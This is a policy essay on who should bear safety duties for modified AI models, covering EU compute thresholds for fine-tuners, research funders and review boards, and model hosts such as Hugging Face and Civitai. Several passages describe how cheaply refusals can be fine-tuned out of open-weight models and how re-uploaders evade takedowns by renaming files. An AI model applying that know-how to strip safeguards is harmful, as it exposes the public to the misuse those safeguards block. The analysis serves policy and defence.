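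original training: 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 operations

trigger: one third of that = 2.4 × 10^23 operations

startup's fine-tuning: 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (1 × 10^9) = 4.8 × 10^19 operations

The startup is below the trigger by a factor of 5,000. At the price assumed earlier, its run costs about $67, and a run that reached the trigger would cost about $330,000. The number of parameters cancels out of the comparison, so for ordinary fine-tuning the rule depends on the amount of training data. The startup would need more than 5 trillion tokens, a third of what the original developer used. The Commission chose a relative threshold partly so that people who modify small models would not face a stricter rule than people who modify large ones.

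Upstream developers do not always disclose their compute. If the modifier can neither reasonably know nor estimate the figure, the Commission substitutes a fixed threshold. This is a third of 10^23 operations (about 3.3 × 10^22) for an ordinary general-purpose model, and a third of 10^25 (about 3.3 × 10^24) for a model with systemic risk. The startup would still be about 700 times below the lower threshold. But that threshold is only about a seventh of the one based on the original model's real compute, so a large modifier has a good reason to find out the real figure.

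A modifier who crosses the threshold must provide technical documentation only for the change, and a copyright policy and training-data summary only for the new data. A modifier outside the EU may also have to appoint a representative there. The duties are much heavier if the original model carries systemic risk, because the Commission presumes that the modified one does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and meet the same requirements for risk assessment, evaluation and security as the largest developers.

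Few modifiers are close to this threshold, and the Commission described the rule as mainly forward-looking. Its guidelines also leave a gap for models that several firms modify in turn. If one firm uses a fifth of the original compute and another then uses another fifth, neither exceeds the one-third threshold, although their combined use does.

It is less clear who is responsible for a change below the trigger. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) infers from the guidelines that the original provider is responsible, even though it had no part in the change. Orrick sees an exception when someone markets the modified model under their own name or trademark, as many fine-tuners do. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide from the law firm CMS, treats a company that fine-tunes modestly and sells a product under its own brand as the provider of an AI system only. That reading fits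 the startup, which sells a finished tool. Orrick's exception is more likely to apply to a firm that publishes the fine-tuned weights under its own name. The guidelines are not binding, as the European Commission acknowledges in its answers to common questions, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point.

Enforcement also works better with large companies than with small ones. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the Commission's AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies. Officials can hold these discussions with a few dozen firms, but hardly with everyone who fine-tunes a model.

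### Compute as a measure of added risk

The Commission expects that a modification about a third the size of the original training will change a model significantly. That is probably right, but Davidson's figures suggest that much smaller modifications can too, since fine-tuning usually cost less than 1 per cent of the original training and could still bring large gains. Technology's Legal Edge, a blog by the law firm DLA Piper, reports that institutions have quickly changed what open-weight models can do by fine-tuning them on fairly small datasets. Removing refusals can cost only a few dollars.

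The amount of compute used to modify a model is a better measure of the modifier's wealth than of the modification's danger. Someone who can pay for a third of a large training run can probably also pay for documentation and testing, so the threshold makes sense for duties that cost money. It makes little sense for a ban on removing safeguards, which costs nothing to obey. The Commission's priorities for 2026 included a review of its compute threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Lowering the threshold would not solve this problem, because a threshold low enough to cover a $7 fine-tuning run would cover almost everyone who fine-tunes a model.

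California considered a threshold based on cost as well as compute. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. A person who fine-tuned one of these models would have become the developer of a new regulated model only by using at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. At the price assumed here, that much compute costs about $42 million, so the compute condition was harder to meet. If compute became more than four times cheaper, the $10 million condition would become the harder one and would keep such a law from gradually reaching modifiers with less money.

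SB 1047 left the original developer responsible for modifications below the bill's thresholds. It required the developer to take reasonable care that modified versions did not pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Developers of open-weight models objected to this requirement because they cannot control what other people do with a model after downloading it.

### When only the modifier has a duty

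A rule that applied only to modifiers could also change how upstream companies behave. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses game theory to show that such a rule can leave the finished product less safe than no rule. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study on 20 July 2026, according to the Gizmodo article *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim* (Yildirim, 2026).

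In the model, a developer first invests in the performance and safety of a general-purpose AI. A specialist firm then improves it for a particular market and sells it, and the two firms share the revenue. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either firm. In their simplest example the firms have equal costs and split the revenue equally, and safety and performance do not affect each other's cost. If the developer contributes an amount of safety *a* and the specialist adds *b*, the final safety is *a* + *b*, and each firm's gain from safety is:

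developer: (a + b)/2 − a²

specialist: (a + b)/2 − b²

Without regulation, each firm contributes 0.25, the point at which a little more safety would cost it as much as its half of the extra revenue. The product ends up with a safety level of 0.5. Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist to reach at least 0.4. This looks harmless, because the firms already exceed it. But the developer now knows that the specialist must reach 0.4 in any case, and can save money by contributing nothing. Its own gain rises slightly, while the product's safety falls to 0.4. Working through the equations for this and two stronger rules gives the following results:

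| Minimum safety level | Developer contributes | Specialist contributes | Final safety | Developer's gain | Specialist's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.4 for the specialist | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.6 for the specialist | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.30 | −0.06 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1.0 for the specialist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A stronger rule for the specialist makes the product safer, but the specialist pays for all of the safety and stays in business only because it also earns money from performance. Binding both firms gives the best result, because each wants the other to invest more but cannot rely on a promise to do so. The rule makes that promise credible.

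Laufer and colleagues prove that every game with these quadratic costs has at least one weak rule for the specialist that backfires, provided that both firms would invest in both safety and performance without regulation. A weak rule is one set at or below the level the firms would have reached anyway. A rule for the developer alone does not backfire in their model, so Gizmodo's headline overstates the result. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares the problem to inspecting restaurants but not their suppliers, and says the model does not measure the effect of any existing law.

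The result applies best to a startup that pays to use a large company's model. It tells us less about open weights, because a startup or hobbyist who downloads a model for free shares no revenue with the original developer. Laufer and colleagues also assume that everyone complies and that a specialist can only add safety. They note that fine-tuning can reduce safety, especially when the weights are open, but they leave that case, which matters most for hobbyists who remove refusals, to later work.

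### Safeguards that survive modification

Duties on upstream developers are useful only if those developers can do something effective. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can check who its customers are, watch for fine-tuning on dangerous data and cut off access. Similarly, EU law already requires firms that sell chemicals usable in bombs to check that a buyer has a legitimate purpose and to report suspicious purchases. These measures don't work once anyone can download the weights, so the developer has to build the protection into the model before release.

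How well this can work is an unsettled technical question. Casper and colleagues list 16 open problems in training data, training methods, tests of modified models, staged release and tracing models after release. They accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make harmful changes slow and expensive. That might deter most hobbyists, but one person with enough money and skill can remove a safeguard and publish the result for everyone else, so making removal cost $10,000 would achieve much less than it seems to.

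A more promising approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data. Knowledge is hard to remove once a model has learned it, but if the model never learned it, a modifier who strips out the refusals gains little. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which filtering greatly reduced what models knew about biological threats. One method used less than 1 per cent of the model's training compute, though it also discarded many harmless documents. For a model that cost $1 million to train, filtering would be a one-time cost to the developer of under $10,000.

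Filtering training data has had uneven results, and one attempt to apply it to OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective. It seems to work better for whole areas of science than for niche topics, and it does not give a model a lasting tendency to refuse harmful requests. Someone modifying the model could also teach it what the filter left out, although collecting the data for this takes more expertise than removing refusals does.

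Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can at least fine-tune the model for harmful purposes to measure how dangerous a determined modifier could make it. This is probably the most practical duty for companies that release open weights, because it does not require them to control strangers. But it helps only if they are willing to delay or cancel a release when the results are bad. A staged release, in which a limited group uses the model first, also gives them a chance to notice unexpected uses while they can still change their plans.

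Cybersecurity is a harder case than biology. Casper and colleagues say it is an open question whether filtering can limit a model's ability to attack computer systems without damaging its ability to defend them. The startup testing a client's network needs much of the same knowledge as a criminal breaking into it, so an upstream developer cannot simply leave that knowledge out.

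## The case for working through research funders and review boards

Academics are probably the easiest group to reach with a safety duty, and reaching them may not require a new AI law. They depend on funders for money, universities for employment, and conferences and journals for recognition. All of these institutions can attach conditions to what they provide. Unlike a pseudonymous hobbyist, a professor who ignores those conditions risks their career.

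The National Science Foundation (NSF) pays for about a quarter of federally supported basic research at US universities and supports around 200,000 scientists, engineers, educators and students a year, according to its Office of Inspector General. A safety condition in its standard terms would apply at many institutions, most of which already have staff who handle biosafety conditions and export-control duties.

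A funder can also act earlier than a journal or a regulator that sees a finished model, because it reads the plan before researchers have chosen the data and run the experiments. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research*, call funding "a rare moment of institutional leverage" because researchers at their university, Stanford, often seek it, while most AI research there goes ahead without review by the board that oversees research on human subjects.

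### What an institutional review board examines

At most American universities, an institutional review board (IRB) must approve research on human subjects before researchers can collect data. The system grew out of the Belmont Report of 1979, a response to abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis study, in which government doctors left Black men untreated for decades. The Common Rule, a federal regulation, turned the report's principles into binding requirements. A researcher sends the board a protocol that describes what participants will do and see, and the board approves it, returns it with comments or, rarely, rejects it. Later changes to the design also need approval.

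An IRB can therefore stop a study before it starts, but it has no authority over most AI research. The Common Rule covers research about people, so a laboratory that trains a model on protein sequences has nothing to submit. Other AI projects do use data about people, but PRIMR's *AI and the "downstream" risks of research*, a post by the head of an association for research-ethics professionals, explains that these data are often public or stripped of names, so using them is largely exempt from review. The people most at risk are usually those on whom someone later uses the model, and they were never subjects of the study.

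Even when a board reviews a study, it is not supposed to consider most of the risk from AI. Under 45 CFR 46.111(a)(2), a board that weighs a study's risks should leave out any long-term effects that might follow when people put the findings to use. PRIMR points out that this is lopsided, because the board may still count the knowledge gained as a benefit. In 2017, for example, researchers claimed to have built an algorithm that recognised sexual orientation from photographs of faces. Critics feared what repressive governments would do with it, but a board following the rule could not take that risk into account.

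The exclusion has a sensible purpose. Without it, a board could block a study of welfare payments because its members disliked the policy the results might support. If the government simply deleted the exclusion, boards set up to protect participants would have to judge the future uses of every study they reviewed, and they would still not review the protein-design model.

### The "hypocrite commits" affair

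In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota tested whether an outsider could slip security flaws into the kernel of Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers. Anyone can propose a change to Linux by sending in a patch. Maintainers review the patch, and if they accept it, it becomes a commit, a permanent entry in the project's history. The researchers sent in what they called "hypocrite commits", patches that looked like small repairs but would have introduced new faults. They did not tell the maintainers about the experiment.

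The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) counts four such patches, one of which turned out to be valid. None got past review. The university's institutional review board determined that the project was not research on human subjects, so it imposed no conditions.

Readers of the Linux news site LWN argued about that decision in the comments under its article *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021). One of them, who was among four researchers who had complained about the study in late 2020, argued that any harm done to people without their consent is unethical, including wasting their time, and that deceiving them makes it worse. Another reader found it absurd to compare the study with medical experiments, and noted that companies routinely send their own staff fake phishing emails. I think the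 complainant had the better argument, because employees usually agree to such tests when they take the job, while the maintainers had not agreed to be tested.

 

The complaint had gone to the chairs of the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, where the researchers had submitted their paper. A kernel developer in the same discussion said the NSF had funded the work. So a review board, a conference and a funder all had some power over the researchers, but the maintainers imposed the first serious penalty.

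In April 2021 the same group sent five more patches. The university says they were honest but poor work from a later project. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable version of Linux, took them for another experiment and announced a ban on "all future contributions from your University". Linux developers then re-reviewed 435 earlier commits from Minnesota, keeping the sound ones and reverting or repairing the rest. LWN's readers noted that 85 developers took part. Even at half an hour per commit, the review would have taken more than 200 hours, which the researchers had imposed without asking anyone. The researchers withdrew the paper, and the university apologised.

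The maintainers could act where the IRB had not because they controlled something the university wanted, and they could withhold it without first settling whether they were "human subjects". Their penalty was crude. It applied to everyone at Minnesota, including people who had nothing to do with the study, and Kroah-Hartman announced it before anyone had established that the new patches were honest. But banning the whole institution gave the university a reason to supervise its own staff, and the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board recommended that it review patches internally before sending them. A lone contributor using an invented name could have evaded a ban by returning under another name.

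### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Stanford set up its Ethics and Society Review (ESR) in 2020 to examine the risks to society that an IRB leaves out. The university's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) does not release grant money until the review is complete.

Applicants attach a short statement to their proposal that describes the risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, and explains how the project's design reduces them. HAI first judges the proposals on scientific merit and forwards those it wants to fund to the panel. At least two academics read each one, score their concern from 1 to 5 and write comments. The panel lets low-concern projects through and asks the other applicants to respond, sometimes more than once. It then recommends whether HAI should fund each project, but HAI makes the final decision.

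By November 2024 the ESR had reviewed over 160 proposals from more than 250 researchers, worth over $67 million, according to a submission to the NSF by Stanford HAI (2024). Bias was the most common concern, raised in 80 per cent of projects, but deliberate misuse came up in 61 per cent. The review is still in use. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* offers about 25 grants of up to $75,000 and requires a one-page ESR statement with each application.

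One project closely resembles the protein-design laboratory. Its researchers wanted to build an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals are toxic. While filling in the ESR statement, they realised that someone could use the tool to find poisons. They promised to publicise its intended uses and monitor how people used it, but the panel urged them to do more. The researchers consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, judged the existing guidance inadequate, and voluntarily returned to the ESR. The ESR then developed a framework for dealing with misuse of AI in biomedicine.

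The process clearly made these researchers notice a danger and take it seriously. Whether it made the tool safer is less clear, because the promised monitoring would fail if they published the weights, as the protein-design laboratory does.

*Ethics and Society Review* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, covers the first year, when the ESR reviewed six large grants and 35 seed grants. The panel asked all six large projects and ten of the seed projects to respond to its comments, and eventually supported every one. Researchers from 23 of the 35 seed projects answered a survey, and 58 per cent of them said the review had influenced the design of their project. All were willing to go through it again. In follow-up interviews with 16 researchers, four could name a specific change. One team was considering rebuilding its whole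 project around privacy.

These are researchers' own accounts, and Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge their limits. They had no measure of what the researchers thought or did beforehand, and some researchers had applied because they liked the idea of an ethics review. The study also did not compare the projects with similar unreviewed ones, or follow them to see whether they caused less harm. The evaluation is good evidence that academics will put up with a review tied to their funding, and modest evidence that the review changes some projects.

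### The National Science Foundation's inquiry

Congress had already ordered something similar nationwide. Section 10343 of the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 (codified in the U.S. Code as *Research ethics*) gave the NSF until August 2024 to require applicants to address ethical and societal considerations where they apply. The NSF requested public comments on 27 August 2024, 18 days after the deadline. According to Social Science Space's *NSF Seeks Input on Research Ethics* (2024), the NSF asked seven questions and said the answers might inform future policies.

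Stanford's scholars replied that the change would be easy. Applicants already write a "broader impacts" statement about how their work could benefit society, and the NSF could ask about possible harm in the same place. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) observes that funders' criteria tend to mention only benefits, so applicants currently have little reason to volunteer possible harms.

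The inquiry seems to have produced no requirement so far. The NSF had prepared a new grant guide for 2026 but postponed it to wait for a government-wide rewrite of grant rules (NSF, *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide*, 2026). In June 2026 the agency published a different draft. *NSF Proposes Sweeping Revision to PAPPG* (Cobb, 2026) lists among the main changes rules on research security, public access and the termination of grants, but no general duty to consider harm to society.

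Even a faithful version of section 10343 would be fairly weak. An applicant could meet it by asserting that no foreseeable risks were apparent, and the NSF's director would decide how much weight to give the answers. The law only encourages grant holders to update their answers each year. Still, the European Union has shown that a large funder can review ethics routinely. Every proposal in line for funding under its Horizon 2020 research programme went through an ethics procedure, as *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* describes. Applicants completed a checklist, outside experts screened most proposals, and those with serious or complex issues got a fuller assessment.

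### Conferences and journals

AI researchers publish much of their most important work at conferences, so the organisers have some power over how the research is done. The three leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, use ethics statements, checklists and ethics flags. Reviewers can flag a paper over how its authors collected data, assessed harm, released a model or prepared for misuse. In 2021 NeurIPS rejected one paper on ethical grounds and accepted several others conditionally.

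*Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) tested whether flags change research. It studied ICLR because ICLR publishes all its submissions and reviews. Reviewers flagged 107 papers in 2022 and 1,100 in 2026, though growth in submissions probably explains part of the increase. The study found 446 flagged papers that had been rejected or withdrawn and later reappeared elsewhere. In 217 cases the authors had changed nothing relevant to the concern, and in another 153 they had mainly changed the wording, for example by adding a paragraph on limitations. They had changed the methods or procedures in question in only 76 cases (17 per cent).

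This result is discouraging, but it measures what happens after a conference can no longer influence the authors. The study leaves out papers that ICLR accepted, where authors may have made changes to get in, and it could not count projects that people abandoned because of a flag. In the 25 review histories that Nishi and colleagues read closely, authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped them after rejection. Usually only one reviewer had raised the concern, so the next conference's reviewers might easily miss it. Nishi and colleagues recommend that authors confidentially disclose earlier flags when they resubmit. This would take little effort and would stop authors from escaping a concern by submitting elsewhere.

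A more basic weakness of journals and conferences is that a laboratory can post its paper and weights online before any reviewer reads them. An editor who later refuses the paper can harm the authors' careers but cannot recall the model. Publication rules can also push researchers towards openness. The NSF's draft guidance would require them to make papers and the underlying data public as soon as a paper appears. The guidance does not cover weights, but a laboratory that wanted to hold something back for safety would be going against the general direction of the rules.

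### Formality, expertise and unfunded work

Any compulsory statement can become a formality. Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019), in *Why research ethics should add retrospective review*, argue that ethics approval has become a "tick box" exercise for some researchers, and propose reviewing projects afterwards as well. At first, applicants to the ESR named risks and then explained why they were unlikely, so the ESR began requiring them to say what they would do about each risk. One engineer told the interviewers that the team had set aside two hours to think up bad uses of its technology, to avoid embarrassment in front of the panel. So a compulsory statement can have some effect if applicants expect a competent person to read it.

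Finding competent reviewers is harder. The ESR's first panels drew on departments from anthropology to computer science and medicine, a good range for questions of fairness or privacy. Judging whether a chemistry model would help someone poison people takes different knowledge, and the toxicity researchers found no adequate guidance even after asking specialists outside the university. Stanford HAI suggests that the NSF bring in extra reviewers for the proposals that need them, which is more realistic than expecting every university to recruit its own experts on weapons and cyberattacks.

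Grant conditions also don't apply to unfunded work. This matters more in AI than in most sciences because modifying a model is cheap. A professor who loses a $75,000 seed grant can still pay for the $7 fine-tuning run described earlier. The university could forbid the run as the professor's employer, so employment rules cover some work that grant terms miss. But neither applies to a student after graduation. The security startup comes under a funder's conditions only if it takes a research grant, and the hobbyist and the library's maintainer mostly have no funder.

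### Political control of grants

A funder that can withdraw money for unsafe research can withdraw it for other reasons. On 29 May 2026, the White House's Office of Management and Budget and 41 agencies proposed to rewrite 2 CFR 200, the rules that govern almost all federal grants. The Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026) describes the main changes. Senior political appointees would review applications before an agency made an award. Where applicable, discretionary grants would have to "demonstrably advance the President's policy priorities". An agency could also end a grant whenever it decided this was in its own interest.

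Expert reviewers would lose influence because the proposal requires that their recommendations "remain advisory", as quoted by Research!America (2026), which campaigns for medical research. The proposal would also make grant terms quicker to change. OMB's later amendments would bind universities automatically, without each agency issuing its own rule (Congressional Research Service, *The Uniform Grants Regulation*, 2026). A government that wanted safety conditions on AI research could use this to introduce them across agencies at once, and its successor could remove them just as quickly.

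The proposal drew almost half a million responses, and opponents threatened to sue (Roll Call, *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules*, 2026). Congress then passed a stopgap spending law that blocked OMB from finishing the rule until 11 December 2026 (Nonprofit Brief, *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law*, 2026). In November, the American Institute of Biological Sciences urged scientists to ask Congress to extend the block (AIBS, *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule*, 2026).

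Agencies already have much of this power. Since 2020 the rules have let them end a grant that no longer serves their priorities, and the Trump administration has terminated billions of dollars' worth of awards, often because it said they did not fit its policies. Researchers therefore have reason to worry that officials would use a vague safety condition against work they disliked for other reasons. A grant agreement could reduce that danger by defining exactly what counts as a breach, letting independent experts decide whether one has occurred, and allowing an appeal. The American Hospital Association, however, reads the 2026 proposal as abolishing the existing appeal processes, as Singh (2026) reports in *US schools, research advocates urge withdrawal of proposed rule on federal grants*.

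## The case for duties on hosting platforms and other services

Pseudonymous hobbyists have no funder, but they need somewhere to publish if they want an audience. For open-weight models that usually means Hugging Face, and for image models it has often meant Civitai, an American site where users share customised image generators. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) describes Hugging Face as a potential "chokepoint" for AI policy. A host can take down an upload without knowing who made it, so a duty on the host also affects uploaders whom regulators could not find.

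Hosting platforms easily pass most of the tests of reach. A company the size of Hugging Face has an address, lawyers and a lot to lose. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, announced that the chipmaker Nvidia had agreed to buy it for $12.93 billion, and put its users at more than 18 million.

Whether Hugging Face can comply depends on the duty. At the growth rate given earlier, about 2,500 models a day, spending ten minutes on each new model would take roughly 50 full-time reviewers. Reviewing the 44,000 or so repositories that account for nearly all downloads at the same pace would take one person about four years. Hugging Face could afford either. In ten minutes, a reviewer could read a model's description and look at its sample outputs, but would need far longer to find out what the model can do.

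### What a host can do

In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a Swiss machine-learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, uploaded his model GPT-4chan to Hugging Face. He had fine-tuned an open model, GPT-J, on over 130 million posts from a forum notorious for racism, then used the result to run a chatbot that posted there more than 30,000 times. Hugging Face had no content policy for such a case. According to Gorwa and Veale, its chief executive, Clément Delangue, stepped in after three days and offered to keep the model online if Kilcher added warnings and disabled the features that let visitors run it with a click. The staff later decided to block access completely.

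Delangue's first offer shows that a host has milder options than deletion. A label warns people who might use a model by mistake. Switching off the "try it" button stops casual visitors, though not anyone who can download a file and follow instructions. A host can also gate the weights, releasing them only to users who accept certain conditions or give their names. Gating would let the university laboratory share its protein-design model with other biologists without giving it to everyone. One of those biologists could still repost the file, but would have had to identify themselves first.

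Hosts can also suspend accounts, but most producers of altered models lose little when suspended and can open a new account with little more than a new e-mail address.

Tracing a model's ancestry is more useful in principle. The simplest tool is a hash, a short code computed from a file's contents. Identical files have identical hashes, so a host can recognise an exact copy under any name. However, changing a single weight changes the hash, so hashes miss any model that a user has fine-tuned or compressed. For those models, the host mostly relies on uploaders to declare which model they started from. Comparing the weights can often reveal the parent model, but this takes more computing and becomes less reliable the more someone has altered the model.

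### Why models are harder to moderate than posts

A moderator can read a post or look at a photograph, but the only practical way to learn what a model file produces is to run it with the right prompts. The host usually cannot see the model's training data.

Gorwa and Veale distinguish two sources of difficulty. One is that models contain content. GPT-J had memorised at least 1 per cent of its training data, so with a suitable prompt it could repeat passages word for word, including private or illegal ones. A model can also produce content that was never in its training data, such as a biography of a private person assembled from individually harmless facts on several sites. Inspecting the training data would not reveal this problem, because it appears only when the model combines the facts.

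The other difficulty is that models are tools. One user objected to the removal of GPT-4chan on this ground, and the objection had some merit, since a model that writes hate speech could help researchers build a filter for it. Image tools also have both harmful and legitimate uses. Software that undresses people in photographs often relies on inpainting, which fills in a selected part of a picture, and ordinary photo editors offer inpainting too.

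GitHub had to decide what security software it would host before it faced the same question about AI. In March 2021 it removed a researcher's demonstration of how to exploit flaws in Microsoft's Exchange e-mail server, which criminals were already attacking. Security researchers complained that GitHub was protecting Microsoft, its owner. GitHub then changed its rules to generally allow such code, but kept the right to restrict it when attackers were using GitHub itself to deliver an attack. This rule is sensible for code because a specialist can read an exploit and see what it does. It would be harder to apply to a model that can write thousands of different exploits on request.

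Testing whether a model can produce sexual images of children may itself create an illegal image. *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models* (2026) proposes ways to check what a model was fine-tuned on without generating images, such as inspecting its parameters. The study leaves controlled experiments to later work, so hosts cannot yet rely on these methods.

In practice, hosts often judge a model by its description. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models whose labels indicated that their safeguards had been removed. The company's policy forbids models designed to break into systems or write malicious code. In early October, Hugging Face took down a model whose name advertised it for "offensive cyber", but left up others by the same creator and a different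 creator's model whose page describes it as built for offensive cybersecurity. The company did not explain the difference to Stokel-Walker.

A rule that depends on the label is easy to evade by changing the label, but a stricter rule against every model without refusals would also affect honest users. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a popular tool for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that it only turns a model into "an answering machine". The security startup needs roughly this kind of model and would have to make one itself if Hugging Face stopped hosting them. Making one would be a small expense for the startup or for a moderately skilled criminal.

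### The law on hosts

A host's legal duties depend on whether a model file counts as content and, if so, whether that content is illegal. Gorwa and Veale concluded in 2024 that model platforms fell between the laws on platforms and the laws on AI. That is still largely true, though less so than in 2024.

The European Union's Digital Services Act defines a hosting service as one that stores information provided by its users. A model file is information, so Hugging Face and Civitai are hosts under the Act. Every host must let people report illegal content, and must give reasons when it removes something. Larger platforms must also offer a free appeal and cooperate with independent bodies that settle disputes. A host is not liable for what its users upload until it knows the material is illegal, and governments may not require it to monitor everything. The Act's definition of illegal content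 is broad enough to include a model, but only if another European or national law forbids that model. Otherwise, a notice about it creates no duty to remove it.

Two size thresholds limit the Act's effect here. Platforms with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover are exempt from the appeal duties and several others. Only platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have to assess and reduce the wider risks their services create. Hugging Face has 18 million users worldwide, so it probably falls short, although the Act counts visitors as well as account holders. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), an audit of sexual deepfakes of members of the European Parliament, objects that the strongest duties therefore miss the small and often offshore sites where most of the harm occurs. It also points out that the Act sets no fixed deadline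 for removal.

American law mostly protects hosts. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher of information that someone else provided. A hobbyist's model file very probably counts as such information, so a person harmed by it would struggle to sue the host. The protection does not extend to federal criminal law or copyright. It is also less certain when the host runs the model on its own servers, because a claimant could argue that the host helped to create the picture the model produced. Courts have not settled that point. Section 230 also protects a host that removes material in good faith, so Hugging Face can moderate as strictly or loosely as it likes.

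The Take It Down Act of 2025 is the main exception. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove an intimate image within 48 hours if the person shown asks them to and did not consent to its publication. They must also try to find identical copies. The Act covers realistic AI-generated images, but it applies only to "visual depictions", and a file of model weights is not one. Someone whose face appears in the sample images on a model's page can therefore use the Act to have those images removed, but not the model.

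Britain's Online Safety Act defines "content" more widely, to include data of any description, so it covers a model file that users share. Platforms must assess the risk that people will encounter illegal content on them, take proportionate steps to reduce it, and remove such content quickly once they know about it. As in Europe, another law has to make the file illegal. Gorwa and Veale argue that British law on child abuse images may already do so, because it covers data that someone can convert into such an image, which arguably includes a model trained for that purpose. The law on sexual images of adults was narrower when Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* looked at it in July 2025. Sharing such images without consent was illegal in both Britain and the United States, but neither had explicitly banned distributing the tools to make them. If Parliament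 makes supplying such a tool a crime, the host's duties can extend to it without any change to the Online Safety Act.

The British regulator, Ofcom, can act quickly against a service it knows. In late 2025, users of the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs, including children (Simmons & Simmons, *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*, 2026). Ofcom wrote to X on 5 January 2026 and had decided on a full investigation by 9 January (Crowell & Moring, *UK regulators move to curb AI nudification tools*). Finding the individual users would have taken far longer.

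Australia comes closest to regulating model hosts directly, because its online safety standards treat platforms that distribute AI models as a separate category. These standards may already have influenced Hugging Face's rules. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, quotes a clause requiring people to "take appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that an upload could help generate child abuse or pro-terror material, and lists it under duties for Australian users. The clause turns a company's public duty into a contract term for uploaders, including some the Australian government could never have identified.

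### Civitai and the re-uploads

Civitai is the best test of whether removal works. Many of its models were LoRAs, small files that adjust a large image model to draw a particular style, object or person. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found nearly 35,000 downloadable models made to imitate identifiable people, most of them on Civitai. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022, and 96 per cent of the models targeted women.

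Civitai had allowed models of real people but forbidden users to post sexual pictures of them on the site. Civitai could not see the pictures that people made at home with a downloaded model, so the rule did nothing about them.

In the spring of 2025, the companies that process Civitai's card payments pressed it to change its policies. In May it announced a ban on models of real people and gave their creators short notice before removing them. Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, researchers at the University of Zurich, found that it deleted at least 50,000 of these models. No government had ordered the removals. The payment companies didn't want to be associated with the material, and Civitai could hardly operate without their services.

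Users had started to prepare before the ban was announced. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how they organised an archive on Discord, downloaded models from Civitai and uploaded them to Hugging Face, partly with software that copied them in batches. In July 2025, 404 Media found over 5,000 of the deleted models there. Most had names such as "LORA" or "Test model", so a search for a celebrity's name would not find them. The archivists also ran a website where people could look up a deleted model by its old name, link or hash and find the copy.

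Transformer then sent Hugging Face a list of such models. The company removed some, left others online and did not ban the most active uploaders. Its head of communications said the team was always working to identify content that broke its rules, and invited people to report more.

Hugging Face could probably have done much better at blocking copies of deleted models with little effort. The Zurich researchers had a list of the deleted models with their hashes, and the archivists' website used hashes to find the copies, so the files must have been identical to the originals. If Hugging Face had been given a shared list of hashes, it could have blocked the copies automatically, as platforms already do with known child abuse images. The archivists would probably have responded by altering each file slightly, but that would have broken their index and made the archive harder to use.

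The ban's effect is harder to judge. The 5,000 re-uploads are about a tenth of the models that Civitai deleted. That is a minimum for how many survived, because other copies may exist elsewhere and thousands of people had already downloaded the files. But a newcomer who once needed only Civitai's search box now had to know about a Discord group or a specialist website. The ban therefore probably reduced casual use much more than the number of models in existence.

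Comparing downloads before and after the removal would settle the matter, but nobody seems to have published that comparison. Civitai and Hugging Face could produce it from their own records. A regulator could require them to do so, and complying would cost them little.

The other available evidence concerns images and is not encouraging. Shultz (2026), in *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, searched for sexual deepfakes of 5,872 members of national parliaments in the EU. Members were no less exposed in countries with specific laws against deepfakes. The Google searches still returned 47 records from one large deepfake site more than a month after the authorities had seized it. Shultz argues that removing images after publication cannot stop people from making new ones with tools they have already downloaded. The comparison between countries is weak evidence about whether the laws work, since a country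 may legislate because it has a bad problem, and deepfakes cross borders.

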